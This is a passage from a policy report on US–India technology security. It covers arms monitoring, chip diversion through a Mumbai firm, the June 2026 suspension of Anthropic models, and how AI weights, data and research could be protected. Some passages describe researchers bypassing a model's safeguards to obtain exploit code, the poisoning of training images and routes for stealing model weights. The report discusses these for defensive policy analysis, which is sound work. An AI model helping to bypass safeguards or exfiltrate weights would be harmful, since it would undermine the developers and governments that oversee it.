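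Choosing the location would reduce the opportunities for spying but would not address Mehta's complaint. Chellaney added that India could not modify the equipment at all and needed American permission to have another country service it. If he was right, these terms give Washington influence over India for as long as the equipment is in service, which may be decades. Kaur replied that the clause let India buy advanced technology that American law would otherwise deny it.

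### How the checks work

Routine monitoring is light. American officials in each country must check at least one piece of equipment every quarter, usually while visiting for another reason, according to the Government Accountability Office's audit *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025). On one visit, an official noticed vehicle markings suggesting that the buyer had given the vehicles to a unit the United States had not approved.

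More sensitive items get enhanced monitoring, in which officials inspect the storage site once a year and count the items by serial number. One official told GAO that he always checked the seals on missile containers, and examined the missile for tampering if a seal was broken. Another had discovered during a count that some night-vision devices were missing.

In May 2026 DSCA set new criteria for deciding which items need enhanced monitoring. Officials must consider whether losing the item would cost the United States an important military or intelligence advantage, expose its encryption, or give terrorists a weapon they could easily carry and hide. A general, an admiral or a civilian of similar rank must sign the request. DSCA says the changes strengthen the programme. But they carry out a presidential order of February 2026, and the Stimson Center, a Washington research organisation, thinks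 the order's instructions on monitoring and retransfer mostly point towards less regulation. Both could be right if the Pentagon ends up monitoring fewer items more closely.

A military AI model might well meet the test on military advantage, but counting serial numbers would not show whether someone had copied its files.

### What American auditors found

The GAO audit found that American officials often failed to follow up on problems they discovered. In February 2025, DSCA's records listed 158 possible violations by buyers around the world, of which 53 were still open. Officials had told the State Department about 23 of the open cases more than three years earlier. For 76 of the 158, the records did not show the State Department's progress or conclusions. In one case, an adversary had obtained American weapons, including an anti-tank missile, and the State Department official responsible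 told the auditors that he had not investigated it.

Since 2019 the State Department had reported only three violations to Congress. GAO examined twelve cases in twelve countries and found that the United States had approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to those countries during the investigations. The main penalty in the Arms Export Control Act is the loss of American arms sales, so buyers have reason to doubt that a violation will bring a serious penalty. Some American officials also preferred not to report minor problems. One told the auditors that colleagues might not report poorly secured night-vision devices, to avoid damaging relations with the country.

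Misuse is harder to detect than loss. GAO found in 2022 that the Pentagon did not design its checks to discover whether buyers were using equipment for the purposes they had promised. Inspectors can confirm from a serial number that a missile launcher is still in storage, but not whom it has been fired at. Officials learned of twelve of the possible violations from news reports or social media, and of fifteen from the buyers.

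Wars make monitoring harder, but more staff can help. Defense News (2025) reported that the Pentagon had records for 44 per cent of the items under enhanced monitoring in Israel in November 2024, down from 69 per cent before the war in Gaza. Early audits in Ukraine also found serious gaps, but The Intercept (2025) reported that monitoring improved markedly after the United States added staff and carried out more checks.

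These figures do not measure how well India complies. A 2007 audit by the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General, *U.S. Dual-Use Export Controls for India Should Continue to Be Closely Monitored*, deals with India directly, though it covers dual-use goods rather than weapons. It found that a 2004 arrangement with India's foreign ministry, meant to strengthen export controls, limited what American inspectors could achieve. The explanation is in a classified appendix. Checks on private Indian companies generally took place on time, but checks on Indian government bodies sometimes did not. In two cases a government body failed to cooperate, and American officials cancelled the check when they should have recorded an unfavourable result.

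The inspector general also found American failures. Twenty-four licences for exports to India required the exporter to notify the Commerce Department within 30 days of shipment, so that officials could arrange a check. Eleven exporters missed the deadline, by between 12 days and more than three years. Officials began eight of the checks over 100 days after shipment, by which time a dishonest buyer could have resold the goods. The audit is almost twenty years old, and both governments may have improved since. It remains relevant because American export rules treat AI chips as dual-use goods.

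### Spies, leaks and Russian radar

The cases below can show how secrets escape, but not how often, and public cases are a poor guide to which country keeps secrets best. If one country suffers ten leaks and discovers eight, while another suffers twenty and discovers two, the first will appear to have had four times as many leaks when it had half as many. Governments also hide many of the leaks they discover.

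India has had spy cases inside its defence establishment. In May 2023 police in Maharashtra arrested the director of a government weapons laboratory in Pune and accused him of giving information about Indian missiles and drones to a Pakistani agent he had met online. The police described the alleged leak as involving Indian secrets, not American ones. If any American information had been involved, India would probably have had to tell Washington under GSOMIA, but neither government would have had to tell the public.

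Indians also have reason to worry about American spying. In 2004 an officer of India's foreign intelligence agency fled abroad, and Indian officials came to believe he had been working for the United States. GSOMIA does not protect against this, because it covers only the secrets that the two governments choose to give each other.

American officials worry more about India's Russian equipment than about Russian spies. In October 2018, a month after signing COMCASA, India signed a contract for Russian S-400 air defence systems. American officials feared that an S-400 operating near American aircraft could record their radar signatures, and that Russian technicians might obtain the recordings. This concern led the United States to remove Turkey, a NATO ally, from the F-35 fighter programme in 2019 after Turkey received the same system. India was not buying the F-35, and its S-400s did not stop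 the United States from announcing the MQ-9B drone sale.

The concern is a possible leak rather than a known one, and GSOMIA would cover only part of it. The agreement presumably bars India from giving Russian technicians an American manual, but a radar can collect information about a passing aircraft without anyone handing over a document. Keeping the two systems apart depends on where India bases them and who services them, so any binding rules are more likely to be in the sales contracts than in GSOMIA.

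The United States has leaked its partners' confidences too. The ambassador had classified the 2008 cable about the leaders' aircraft until May 2018, but WikiLeaks published it years earlier in a huge collection of American diplomatic cables. It disclosed the text of the clause and Narayanan's private remarks about the wording. GSOMIA probably did not apply, because the cable was an American record of a diplomatic conversation, not a military secret that India had handed over. Indian officials could still reasonably conclude that what they told American diplomats might be published.

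A later leak did expose military secrets. In 2023 Jack Teixeira, a junior member of the US Air National Guard, posted classified documents in an online chat group. They included details of Ukraine's air defences and of private discussions among South Korean officials. Teixeira worked in computer support and had no need to know most of what he read. A federal court sentenced him to fifteen years in prison in November 2024. The United States asks its partners to match its standard of protection, but his case shows that American agencies do not always meet it.

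### AI servers from Mumbai

The clearest public case of advanced AI hardware passing through India involves Shreya Life Sciences, a drug company with offices in Mumbai. Using data from two trade-tracking firms, Lin, Srivastava and colleagues (2024) found in *How a Mumbai drugmaker is helping Putin get Nvidia AI chips* that Shreya shipped 1,111 of Dell's most advanced servers to Russia between April and August 2024. Specifications for 998 of them listed Nvidia's H100, then one of the most sought-after chips for training AI. This model normally holds eight such chips, so the 998 servers probably contained about 8,000. The United States and the European Union both restricted the export of these servers to Russia.

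The trade data are good evidence that the servers went to Russia, though they do not show who used them there or for what. None of the agreements with India covered the shipments. GSOMIA and its annex protect classified information, but the servers were commercial products. The 2009 monitoring clause applies to equipment that India's government buys from the US government, but the exporter was a private company. The Commerce Department was the agency with the power to check dual-use goods, but it would first have needed a reason to look at a drug company.

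Washington's options afterwards were limited. Nover pointed out in *Middlemen help US chips into China and Russia* that India does not have to enforce American sanctions, so it was unclear what the United States could do unless Dell or Nvidia had knowingly taken part. American officials can blacklist a foreign company to make it harder for it to buy American technology again, but that would not bring back servers already in Russia.

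Reports from late 2026 describe similar problems elsewhere. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia shipped over $800 million in AI hardware to blacklisted partner* (2026) described a report that Nvidia kept supplying Megaspeed, a Singapore company, after putting it on an internal block list. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) covered a CBS News investigation that found some Chinese-owned companies based in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia. The Mumbai shipments are therefore better evidence that an agreement between two defence ministries does little to control a private company reselling commercial hardware than that India is an unusually risky partner, for which they are weak evidence.

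## How American AI reaches India today

Nearly all the American AI that Indians use is commercial and falls outside the defence agreements. An Indian firm that wants to use Claude, the family of AI models made by the American company Anthropic, signs a contract with Anthropic or with a cloud company that resells access. Neither India's defence ministry nor the Pentagon is a party to these contracts. Tata Consultancy Services, one of India's largest technology companies, has partnered with Anthropic to provide Claude to 50,000 Tata employees in 56 countries and to build products on it for banks, hospitals and public bodies.

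The American government can still stop the trade through export law. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which dual-use goods, software and technology need a licence before they leave the United States. BIS deals mainly with the American seller, so the Indian government has no agreement to invoke if it changes the rules. The rules can change quickly, as India learned in June 2026.

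### Licences for chips and weights

In January 2025, a week before President Joe Biden left office, BIS issued its *AI Diffusion Rule*, which sorted countries by how far Washington trusted them with AI. The rule would have required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, and a licence to export the weights of the largest closed models (those whose developers do not publish the weights). Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) puts the threshold for closed models at more than 10^26 computing operations in training. At a realistic 400 trillion operations a second each, 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips would take about 290 days to do that much work.

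BIS added exceptions for buyers in countries that raised no security or foreign policy concerns. Eighteen close partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, received the easiest terms. India was in a middle group with most of the world, where each country could import roughly 50,000 advanced chips through 2027. Small orders and sales to specially vetted companies did not count toward that limit. India had better standing for many other dual-use goods, because the United States had moved it into a favoured group for those in 2018.

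The White House offered to double the limit for any country in the middle group whose government signed an arrangement bringing its export controls and technology security into line with American ones. Like the foundational agreements, the offer required a country to accept American security rules before it could receive more. India never had to decide whether to accept. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

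The administration promised a replacement but did not issue one for eighteen months. Older restrictions aimed at China stayed in force. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) describes one from 2023, which requires a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the company is located. A Chinese firm's subsidiary in Bengaluru would therefore need a licence for chips that an Indian firm in the same city could buy without one.

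Chinese companies could get around this restriction by renting the chips over the internet from a data centre in a third country. On 19 November 2026 BIS closed much of this gap with a new rule. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. American exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo.

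According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS sets the threshold for "significant" at 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it processes. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. In an invented example, an Indian company rents chips at two sites to a Chinese-owned customer.

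| Site | H100s rented to the customer | TPP | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mumbai | 600 | 9.5 million | No |
| Chennai | 300 | 4.7 million | No |
| Both, if linked | 900 | 14.2 million | Yes |

BIS adds the two sites together if they share resources, balance their workloads and replicate data as a single system. The rule also applies if the company bought the chips for Indian customers and took on a Chinese customer later. Data centres that were already above the threshold when the rule took effect have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

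These conditions resemble the limits on use and retransfer in arms sales, because they restrict what the buyer may do with the chips long after delivery. But no Indian ministry has promised to enforce them. They depend on what private companies know about their customers, and a data centre operator could hide a Chinese customer behind an Indian intermediary.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS thinks buyers there might divert them. India is not one of the five, and it also appears to be outside the older groups of countries for which the rule restored licence requirements. Ordinary sales to Indian companies with Indian customers therefore probably need no licence.

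The November rule formally removed the export classification that the diffusion rule had created for model weights, so no category in the regulations now names them. Unpublished weights probably still count as technology under the general rules, but those rules require no licence for many exports to friendly countries. For now, commercial incentives protect weights more than export rules do, because companies such as Anthropic earn money by selling access to their best models and have little reason to give a customer the weights.

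### The cut-off of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was exceptionally good at finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them. Anthropic limited access to Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme that uses its models to defend computer systems.

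Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. in Washington and almost 3 a.m. in India, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order applied to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had roughly 90 minutes to act, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

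Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, the company said it disagreed with the order but would comply. Its other models kept working, so an Indian company that used Fable 5 could switch to an older Claude model, though it would lose whatever the newer one did better.

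Lutnick's order was an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that BIS has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, but had never used one so broadly. BIS does not publish these letters, but Bloomberg obtained a copy of this one and published it on 16 June.

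The letter did not explain the danger. The government had learned that Amazon's researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that much weaker models could do the same. Every model it tested reproduced the attack code, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. If so, barring foreigners from Fable 5 denied them little that they could not get elsewhere. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but it named the models, so other researchers could check the claim.

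The government restored access in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations without a licence because he had decided that suitable safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that the exemption covered foreign employees of these organisations and of Anthropic. All the organisations Anthropic described were American. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 became available again the next day, nineteen days after the shutdown. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases.

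Anthropic had promised to report security risks and to work with the government on how it releases future models. Under the settlement, the Commerce Department reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke those promises or circumstances changed, according to Cybersecurity News (2026). India could therefore lose access through no fault of its own, because of a dispute between an American company and the US government.

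### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick's letter rested on the claim that a company exports an AI model when it lets a foreigner use it, which many lawyers doubt. When someone in Pune types a question, Anthropic's servers run the model and send back an answer. The user never receives the weights or the code. Mayer Brown points out that BIS concluded in three published opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software over a network is not an export if the software stays where it is. In June 2026 Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought it lacked that power.

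The order also covered foreigners in the United States, under a doctrine called "deemed export". If a company shows controlled technology to an Indian engineer in California who is not a permanent resident, the law treats this as sending the technology to India. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the doctrine fits a model's weights much better than its answers. An employee who works directly with the weights probably receives controlled technology, but a customer sees only the answers.

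The government's best reply may be distillation, in which a rival sends a model an enormous number of questions and uses the answers to train its own model. Access can therefore gradually give away some of what the weights contain. Harvard Law Review responds by comparing this to ordinary software. Skilled engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that customers run, but the deemed export rule does not cover that version. The comparison is good in law but less reassuring in practice, because a rival can automate distillation, and Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing it.

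The legal basis was also odd for an order that affected India. Lutnick cited a rule against helping the military intelligence services of certain countries, which include China, Russia and Venezuela but not India. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using those grounds against all foreigners.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the Commerce Department had exceeded its authority. The government lifted the controls a week later, so a court may never decide the question. The answer may matter less to India than it seems, because a company threatened with criminal penalties is unlikely to keep serving foreign customers while it waits for a ruling, even if the order's legality is doubtful.

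Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order beforehand and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). Under the Arms Export Control Act, by contrast, the United States can stop a country's arms purchases because of a violation only if the president or Congress formally determines that one occurred.

### What India asked for and what it heard

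The shutdown strengthened an old Indian argument about depending on American suppliers. Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* that within two days, Indians were debating a proposed fund of $5 billion a year to build the country's own AI, while others wanted India to adopt open-source models. Kumar reported in *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development* that the government had begun to plan domestically controlled AI infrastructure.

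A model with public weights would protect India from another cut-off, since nobody can withdraw a file India has already downloaded. It would be a fallback, as Data Link II is for the navy's aircraft. But several of the strongest open models are Chinese, which creates a different problem because India has fought China on their shared border.

Less than two weeks after the shutdown, India raised the matter in Washington at a summit of Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate on AI supply chains. S. Krishnan, the top civil servant in India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, led the delegation. He said that India could not build models such as Claude into its digital infrastructure if they might suddenly stop working, according to ANI's *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026). The uses under discussion included healthcare and farming.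 A nineteen-day outage could leave a hospital without a system it relied on.

In *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands* (Seth, 2026), Krishnan said on 25 June that American officials had "certainly mentioned" in their response that "access to technology, once it is provided, will not be cut off". He added, "I think that was an assurance."

Krishnan was evidently describing a conversation, and neither government appears to have published a written version of the assurance. His wording suggests that he was interpreting what the Americans had said. He did not name the official who gave the assurance or say whether it bound the Commerce Department, which had sent the letter. ANI's *US-India AI Technology Approvals and Security Talks* (2026), published five days later, quotes him making the noticeably weaker claim that "we were given an understanding of how the US looks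 at this particular issue". In the same report, Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state responsible for Pax Silica, stressed that the United States would release models gradually to trusted partners.

Even if the Americans meant it as a promise, it would apply only "once" they had provided a technology, so Washington could still delay a new model or never release it to India. Krishnan said the Americans were considering a review of models before release, which would move the decision earlier. That would help India, because a hospital can plan around a model it has not yet received much more easily than it can replace one that is suddenly withdrawn.

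The letter withdrawing the controls is hard to reconcile with the assurance. Five days after Krishnan spoke, the Commerce Department reserved the right to reimpose them, and none of the reported terms exempted India. A written condition in an official letter is better evidence of American policy than a remark that only the Indian side has reported.

Indian officials announced a promise of "no disruptions" with COMCASA, and that promise may appear in the signed agreement. India seems to have no comparable promise to invoke for AI.

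### Access after June

When the controls ended, foreigners did not immediately get the same access as Americans. On 30 June Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only to a group of American organisations. It said it was still working with the government to expand access to other members of Project Glasswing, including international ones. Any Indian organisations in the programme therefore had to wait for a decision that Washington had a say in, although the law no longer required a licence.

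Mayer Brown reports that on 26 June another American developer initially limited its newest models to "a small group of trusted partners" at the US government's request, and had told the government who they were. The company described this as a short-term step. If the practice continues, Indian access to the most capable models will depend partly on informal requests, which are harder to predict or challenge than a published rule.

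The two governments continued talking in July, and in November CERT-In, the Indian government agency that responds to cyberattacks, gained access to advanced American AI. It uses the AI in an isolated environment with limited data. Both restrictions make sense for a model that can find security flaws. If CERT-In used the model to check the live software that runs a regional power grid, a mistake could cause a blackout. The model can instead test an attack on an isolated copy without touching the grid.

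The limit on data also protects India from its supplier. A search for flaws produces a list of the grid's weak points, which would be valuable to any intelligence agency. Anthropic requires customers of Fable 5 to let it keep their data for 30 days so it can investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards. If a similar condition applied to CERT-In, the list might stay on an American company's servers for a month. The protection therefore depends on who runs the isolated environment and who can read its records.

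This arrangement is much closer to COMCASA than to BECA. India uses something sensitive that the supplier still controls, and a barrier limits what passes between them, as the filters on CENTRIXS do. The supplier can end the arrangement by closing the account, without having to recover anything from India.

Most Indian customers have no such environment, but some can use American models on servers in India. Anthropic sells Fable 5 through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all have data centres in the country. If a cloud company runs a model in Mumbai, an Indian bank's questions and the model's answers can stay in India.

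Hosting in India would do much less to prevent a cut-off. In June Anthropic suspended Fable 5 on its own service and all three cloud services, and hosting the model in Mumbai would not have prevented this. Local hosting may even strengthen Washington's legal position, because it requires sending a copy of the weights to India, which fits the ordinary meaning of an export much better than sending an answer does.

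Anthropic announced in December that it would open a lab in India, which could eventually bring Indians closer to research on the models as well as their use. The company would also have more Indian staff, and an order like the one in June could lock them out of their own employer's models. Lutnick's second letter exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, but he took two weeks to issue it. Anthropic would have to decide whether researchers in India may work directly with weights or only use the models remotely, as customers do. Direct access to weights would make the lab far more useful for research and more exposed to export law.

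| What India receives | Who controls it day to day | How Washington can intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | The Indian data centre that bought them | Licence rules, including limits on serving Chinese companies |
| Weights on a cloud company's servers in India | The cloud company and the developer | General export rules or a letter to the company |
| Answers from a model hosted abroad | The developer or cloud company | A letter to the company, on disputed legal grounds |
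| CERT-In's isolated access | Depends on who runs the environment | A letter or an informal request to the supplier |

### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

India has also signed political declarations on AI with the United States. It joined Pax Silica on 20 February 2026, the last day of the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. Bhandari (2026), who had not expected India to sign so soon, writes in *India Signs the Pax Silica* that the declaration appears to focus on semiconductors. News On AIR's *US Secretary Jacob Helberg Calls Pax Silica Declaration Blueprint for Future Innovation* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg spoke at the ceremony of a shared commitment to innovation and a "pro-innovation approach" to AI.

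India's membership did not protect it from the cut-off less than four months later. Britain, Japan and Australia were also members by the time of the June summit, and Lutnick's letter made no exception for their citizens either. The group had promised to cooperate on supply chains, but the American government evidently did not think this promise limited its power to cut off supplies.

At the June summit, 35 countries signed a separate declaration on AI, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). They committed to policies that favour growth over strict regulation, as summarised in MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). This commitment concerns domestic AI regulation. It does not give signatories any right to another country's models or set a standard for guarding them.

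The San Francisco Declaration deals more directly with security. India signed it on 15 November 2026 with the United States and eight other countries. Open Magazine's *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition* gives its full title as the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports that the signatories agreed to treat protecting critical technology supply chains as a shared task.

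Makhana Mornings' *India’s new AI supply-chain declaration reaches beyond the chip* (2026) gives the fullest summary of the terms. The declaration covers software, materials and technical knowledge, along with the energy, communications and ports that AI depends on. The participants intend to set up working groups, and the announcement proposed five subjects: innovation policy, adoption of AI, supply chains, security hubs and resilience. The text does not name China, ban any supplier or give India automatic access to controlled technology.

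Like the foundational agreements, the San Francisco Declaration does not oblige the United States to supply anything. But those agreements contain working rules, such as who may see a map and how a custodian signs for a radio, and the published accounts of the declaration include nothing that specific. The working groups could write such rules later, and the mention of technical knowledge and security hubs gives them a reason to do so.

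Singapore's experience suggests that signing the declaration changes little in the meantime. Singapore and India both signed it on 15 November. Four days later, the new BIS rule began to require licences for most advanced chips going to Singapore, because American officials feared that buyers there would divert them. The requirement did not apply to India, but the declaration cannot explain the difference, since both countries had signed it.

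## What AI weights, data and research need, and what the agreements supply

If the working groups proposed under the San Francisco Declaration ever write security rules for AI, they will need different rules for weights, data and research. A developer can keep weights in one secure place, but data often describe people who have privacy rights, and much research exists only in researchers' heads.

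### Why one stolen copy is enough

A frontier model's weights are the product of training that takes thousands of chips, huge amounts of data and years of accumulated know-how. The American research organisation RAND (2024) cited a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4. A thief with the weights would need only the computing power to run the model, whose cost RAND put at less than half a cent for about 750 words, and the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into. The thief might be able to work out the architecture from the weights themselves.

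A stolen copy of a model's weights works as well as the original, and the thief can copy it again. The developer cannot see how the thief uses it or cut off the thief's access. Google DeepMind (2025) warns that anyone with access to the weights can remove most of a model's safeguards.

RAND counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two: Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024. Meta had given LLaMA to approved researchers, and Mistral had given its model to an early customer. Both leaks seem to have come from people the developer trusted, and India would also be a trusted recipient if it received weights.

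RAND ranks security by the strongest attacker that a system should stop. Each of its five levels includes the measures from the levels below.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Access controls, multifactor login |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Few people with access, software that makes copying hard |
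| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, protection equal to that for top secret material |

The threats fall into nine kinds, including stolen passwords, physical intrusion, compromised suppliers and recruited staff. Strong protection against one kind does not make up for weak protection against another.

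RAND based the levels largely on interviews with 32 specialists, so they reflect informed judgement rather than measured rates of theft. The specialists mostly agreed about the first two levels but disagreed sharply about the last two. Some thought the level 3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND concluded that reaching level 5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

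In March 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft of rules for security level 5, which they want AI companies to be able to reach by 2028 or 2029. The rules are meant to protect against an attack comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The main defence is a network with no connection to the outside world. The weights stay in an even more isolated part of that network, inside a single facility. Because companies cannot issue government security clearances, Thiergart and colleagues rely on private background checks, but they concede that these may not be enough.

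One of their measures takes advantage of the size of the files by limiting how fast data can leave the hardware. A thief could copy 2 terabytes of weights over an unrestricted link of 10 gigabits a second in about 27 minutes. At one megabyte a second, the theft would take 23 days, giving the developer much longer to notice it. The link could still carry more than 150,000 words of answers every second. RAND's specialists disagreed about this measure too. Some considered it extremely useful, and others thought it would be ineffective and would get in the way of legitimate work.

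Leading developers have mostly announced protection against attackers weaker than states. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* describes more than 100 security controls that the company adopted in May 2025, mainly against sophisticated non-state attackers. They include early limits on outgoing data and a rule that two people must authorise access to weights. The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets a standard of "Security Level 2+" for models that people could seriously misuse, according to the analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. This standard adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers to RAND's level 2.

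In February, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that a company might be unable to reach the highest security levels alone, and it published nonbinding goals for its future security. In November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and he gave the security of its weights as one of the two main reasons. The United States could therefore hardly claim that its own companies meet the standard it might want from India.

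### Data: secrecy, privacy and tampering

India and the United States might share satellite images, sonar recordings, crop surveys or hospital scans to train and test AI. The existing agreements are strongest on keeping such data secret. GSOMIA covers classified information, and BECA probably covers unclassified maps.

Training a model makes such promises harder to keep, because a model can memorise parts of its training data and repeat them to later users. If India trained one on American sonar recordings and the United States then asked for the recordings back, India could delete the files but could not easily remove what the model had learned. The two governments would need to agree in advance who may use the model and whether India must destroy it along with the data.

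The defence agreements protect government secrets, but sharing personal data also falls under privacy law, which protects the people the data describe. A hospital in Chennai could keep its chest scans secure and still break the law by giving them to an American developer for a purpose its patients never agreed to. India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 relies largely on consent and lets the government restrict transfers to countries it names. It also lets the government exempt state bodies for reasons such as security, so military data might not be subject to the rules that apply to the hospital. The announced terms of the defence agreements don't deal with consent or give patients a way to complain.

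Tampered data can do harm even if nobody leaks them. If an enemy altered a small share of the images used to train a ship detector, the detector might recognise almost every vessel but miss the one that mattered. Thiergart and colleagues would treat outside data much like a hardware delivery, holding them in a separate area until automated tools and human reviewers had checked them. But they admit even the best checks cannot reliably catch a sophisticated attacker.

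India could check a suspicious map against its own surveys, but it could not check millions of training images this way. A digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from a file, can show whether anyone changed the data between Washington and New Delhi, but not whether the data were sound when they left. The filters on CENTRIXS would probably also let through a normal-looking picture with a false label.

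### Research: ideas that people carry

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a companion report on protecting research that RAND published in July 2026, covers the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Between 2012 and 2023, better techniques halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a laboratory with two years of unpublished improvements could do as much with one chip as its competitors could with eight.

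Such an idea may fit in a 1,000-word description, which takes up about 6 kilobytes and would pass through the limit of one megabyte a second in less than a hundredth of a second. Participants in the RAND study said that even a major advance could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. The study lists 44 ways research can leak, six more than for weights. Several depend on careless people or poor procedures, so even amateurs could exploit them.

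A thief can run stolen weights at once, but needs chips, data and skilled engineers to profit from a stolen idea. An idea may still be worth more in the long run, because the thief can use it in every later model. An idea gives an advantage until someone else discovers it, which can take anywhere from a few weeks to years.

RAND's main defence is to divide the work so that few people know a whole method. At level 2, researchers share sensitive work only with colleagues who need it. Level 3 adds formal compartments and spot checks on staff. Level 4 adds strict rules on foreign travel and requires staff to report relationships. At level 5, researchers might have to live on site and cannot work remotely, and nobody may belong to two of the most sensitive compartments. These rules seriously hinder research, because researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas.

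The study, too, is a collection of expert opinion, drawn from 20 specialists. They agreed that people were the greatest risk but disagreed about costly physical measures such as soundproofed and shielded rooms. Those with intelligence backgrounds mostly thought these measures essential for defending against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted they were worth the money.

Rules for equipment barely cover AI weights, data and research. A custodian can sign for a radio and an inspector can count missiles, but neither can check how many people remember a training method.

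### How well the existing mechanisms fit

| Existing mechanism | Weights | Data | Research ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification marks and need to know (GSOMIA) | Fit if a government classifies them; gap for commercial weights | Fit for military secrets; gap for privacy | Partial fit: covers spoken information, but only classified work |
| Cleared companies and staff (Industrial Security Annex) | Partial fit: classified information only | Partial fit: classified information only | Partial fit: staff who leave keep what they know |
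| Custodians and registers (COMCASA) | Partial fit: track authorised copies | Partial fit: track authorised copies | Gap |
| Keys that the supplier can withhold (COMCASA) | Gap once someone has a readable copy | Gap once someone has a readable copy | Gap |
| Filtered feeds (CENTRIXS) | Partial fit: could block or slow large files | Partial fit: could miss altered data | Gap: an idea fits in a short message |
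| Retransfer bans (BECA, arms sales) | Partial fit: forbid passing on copies but cannot undo it | Fit for raw data; partial fit for models trained on them | Partial fit: breaches are hard to prove |
| Inspection (end-use monitoring) | Partial fit: checks the site but cannot find hidden copies | Partial fit: checks the site but cannot find hidden copies | Gap |

The two governments made these arrangements for military secrets and equipment with serial numbers. Commercial AI weights are neither, but several of the methods would be useful if a new agreement applied them to weights.

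RAND recommends that developers keep weights on a small number of closely watched machines and track every copy, much as a COMSEC account tracks radios. A custodian in India could record where each authorised copy was and who had used it. The register would not list stolen copies, but keeping the weights on fewer machines would leave fewer places to steal them from.

Thiergart and colleagues identify a gap in their own draft that government vetting could fill. A company can interview an applicant's references but cannot search intelligence files for links to a foreign spy service. The Indian officials who vouch for companies under the Industrial Security Annex could do the same for unclassified weights, though they would need new authority.

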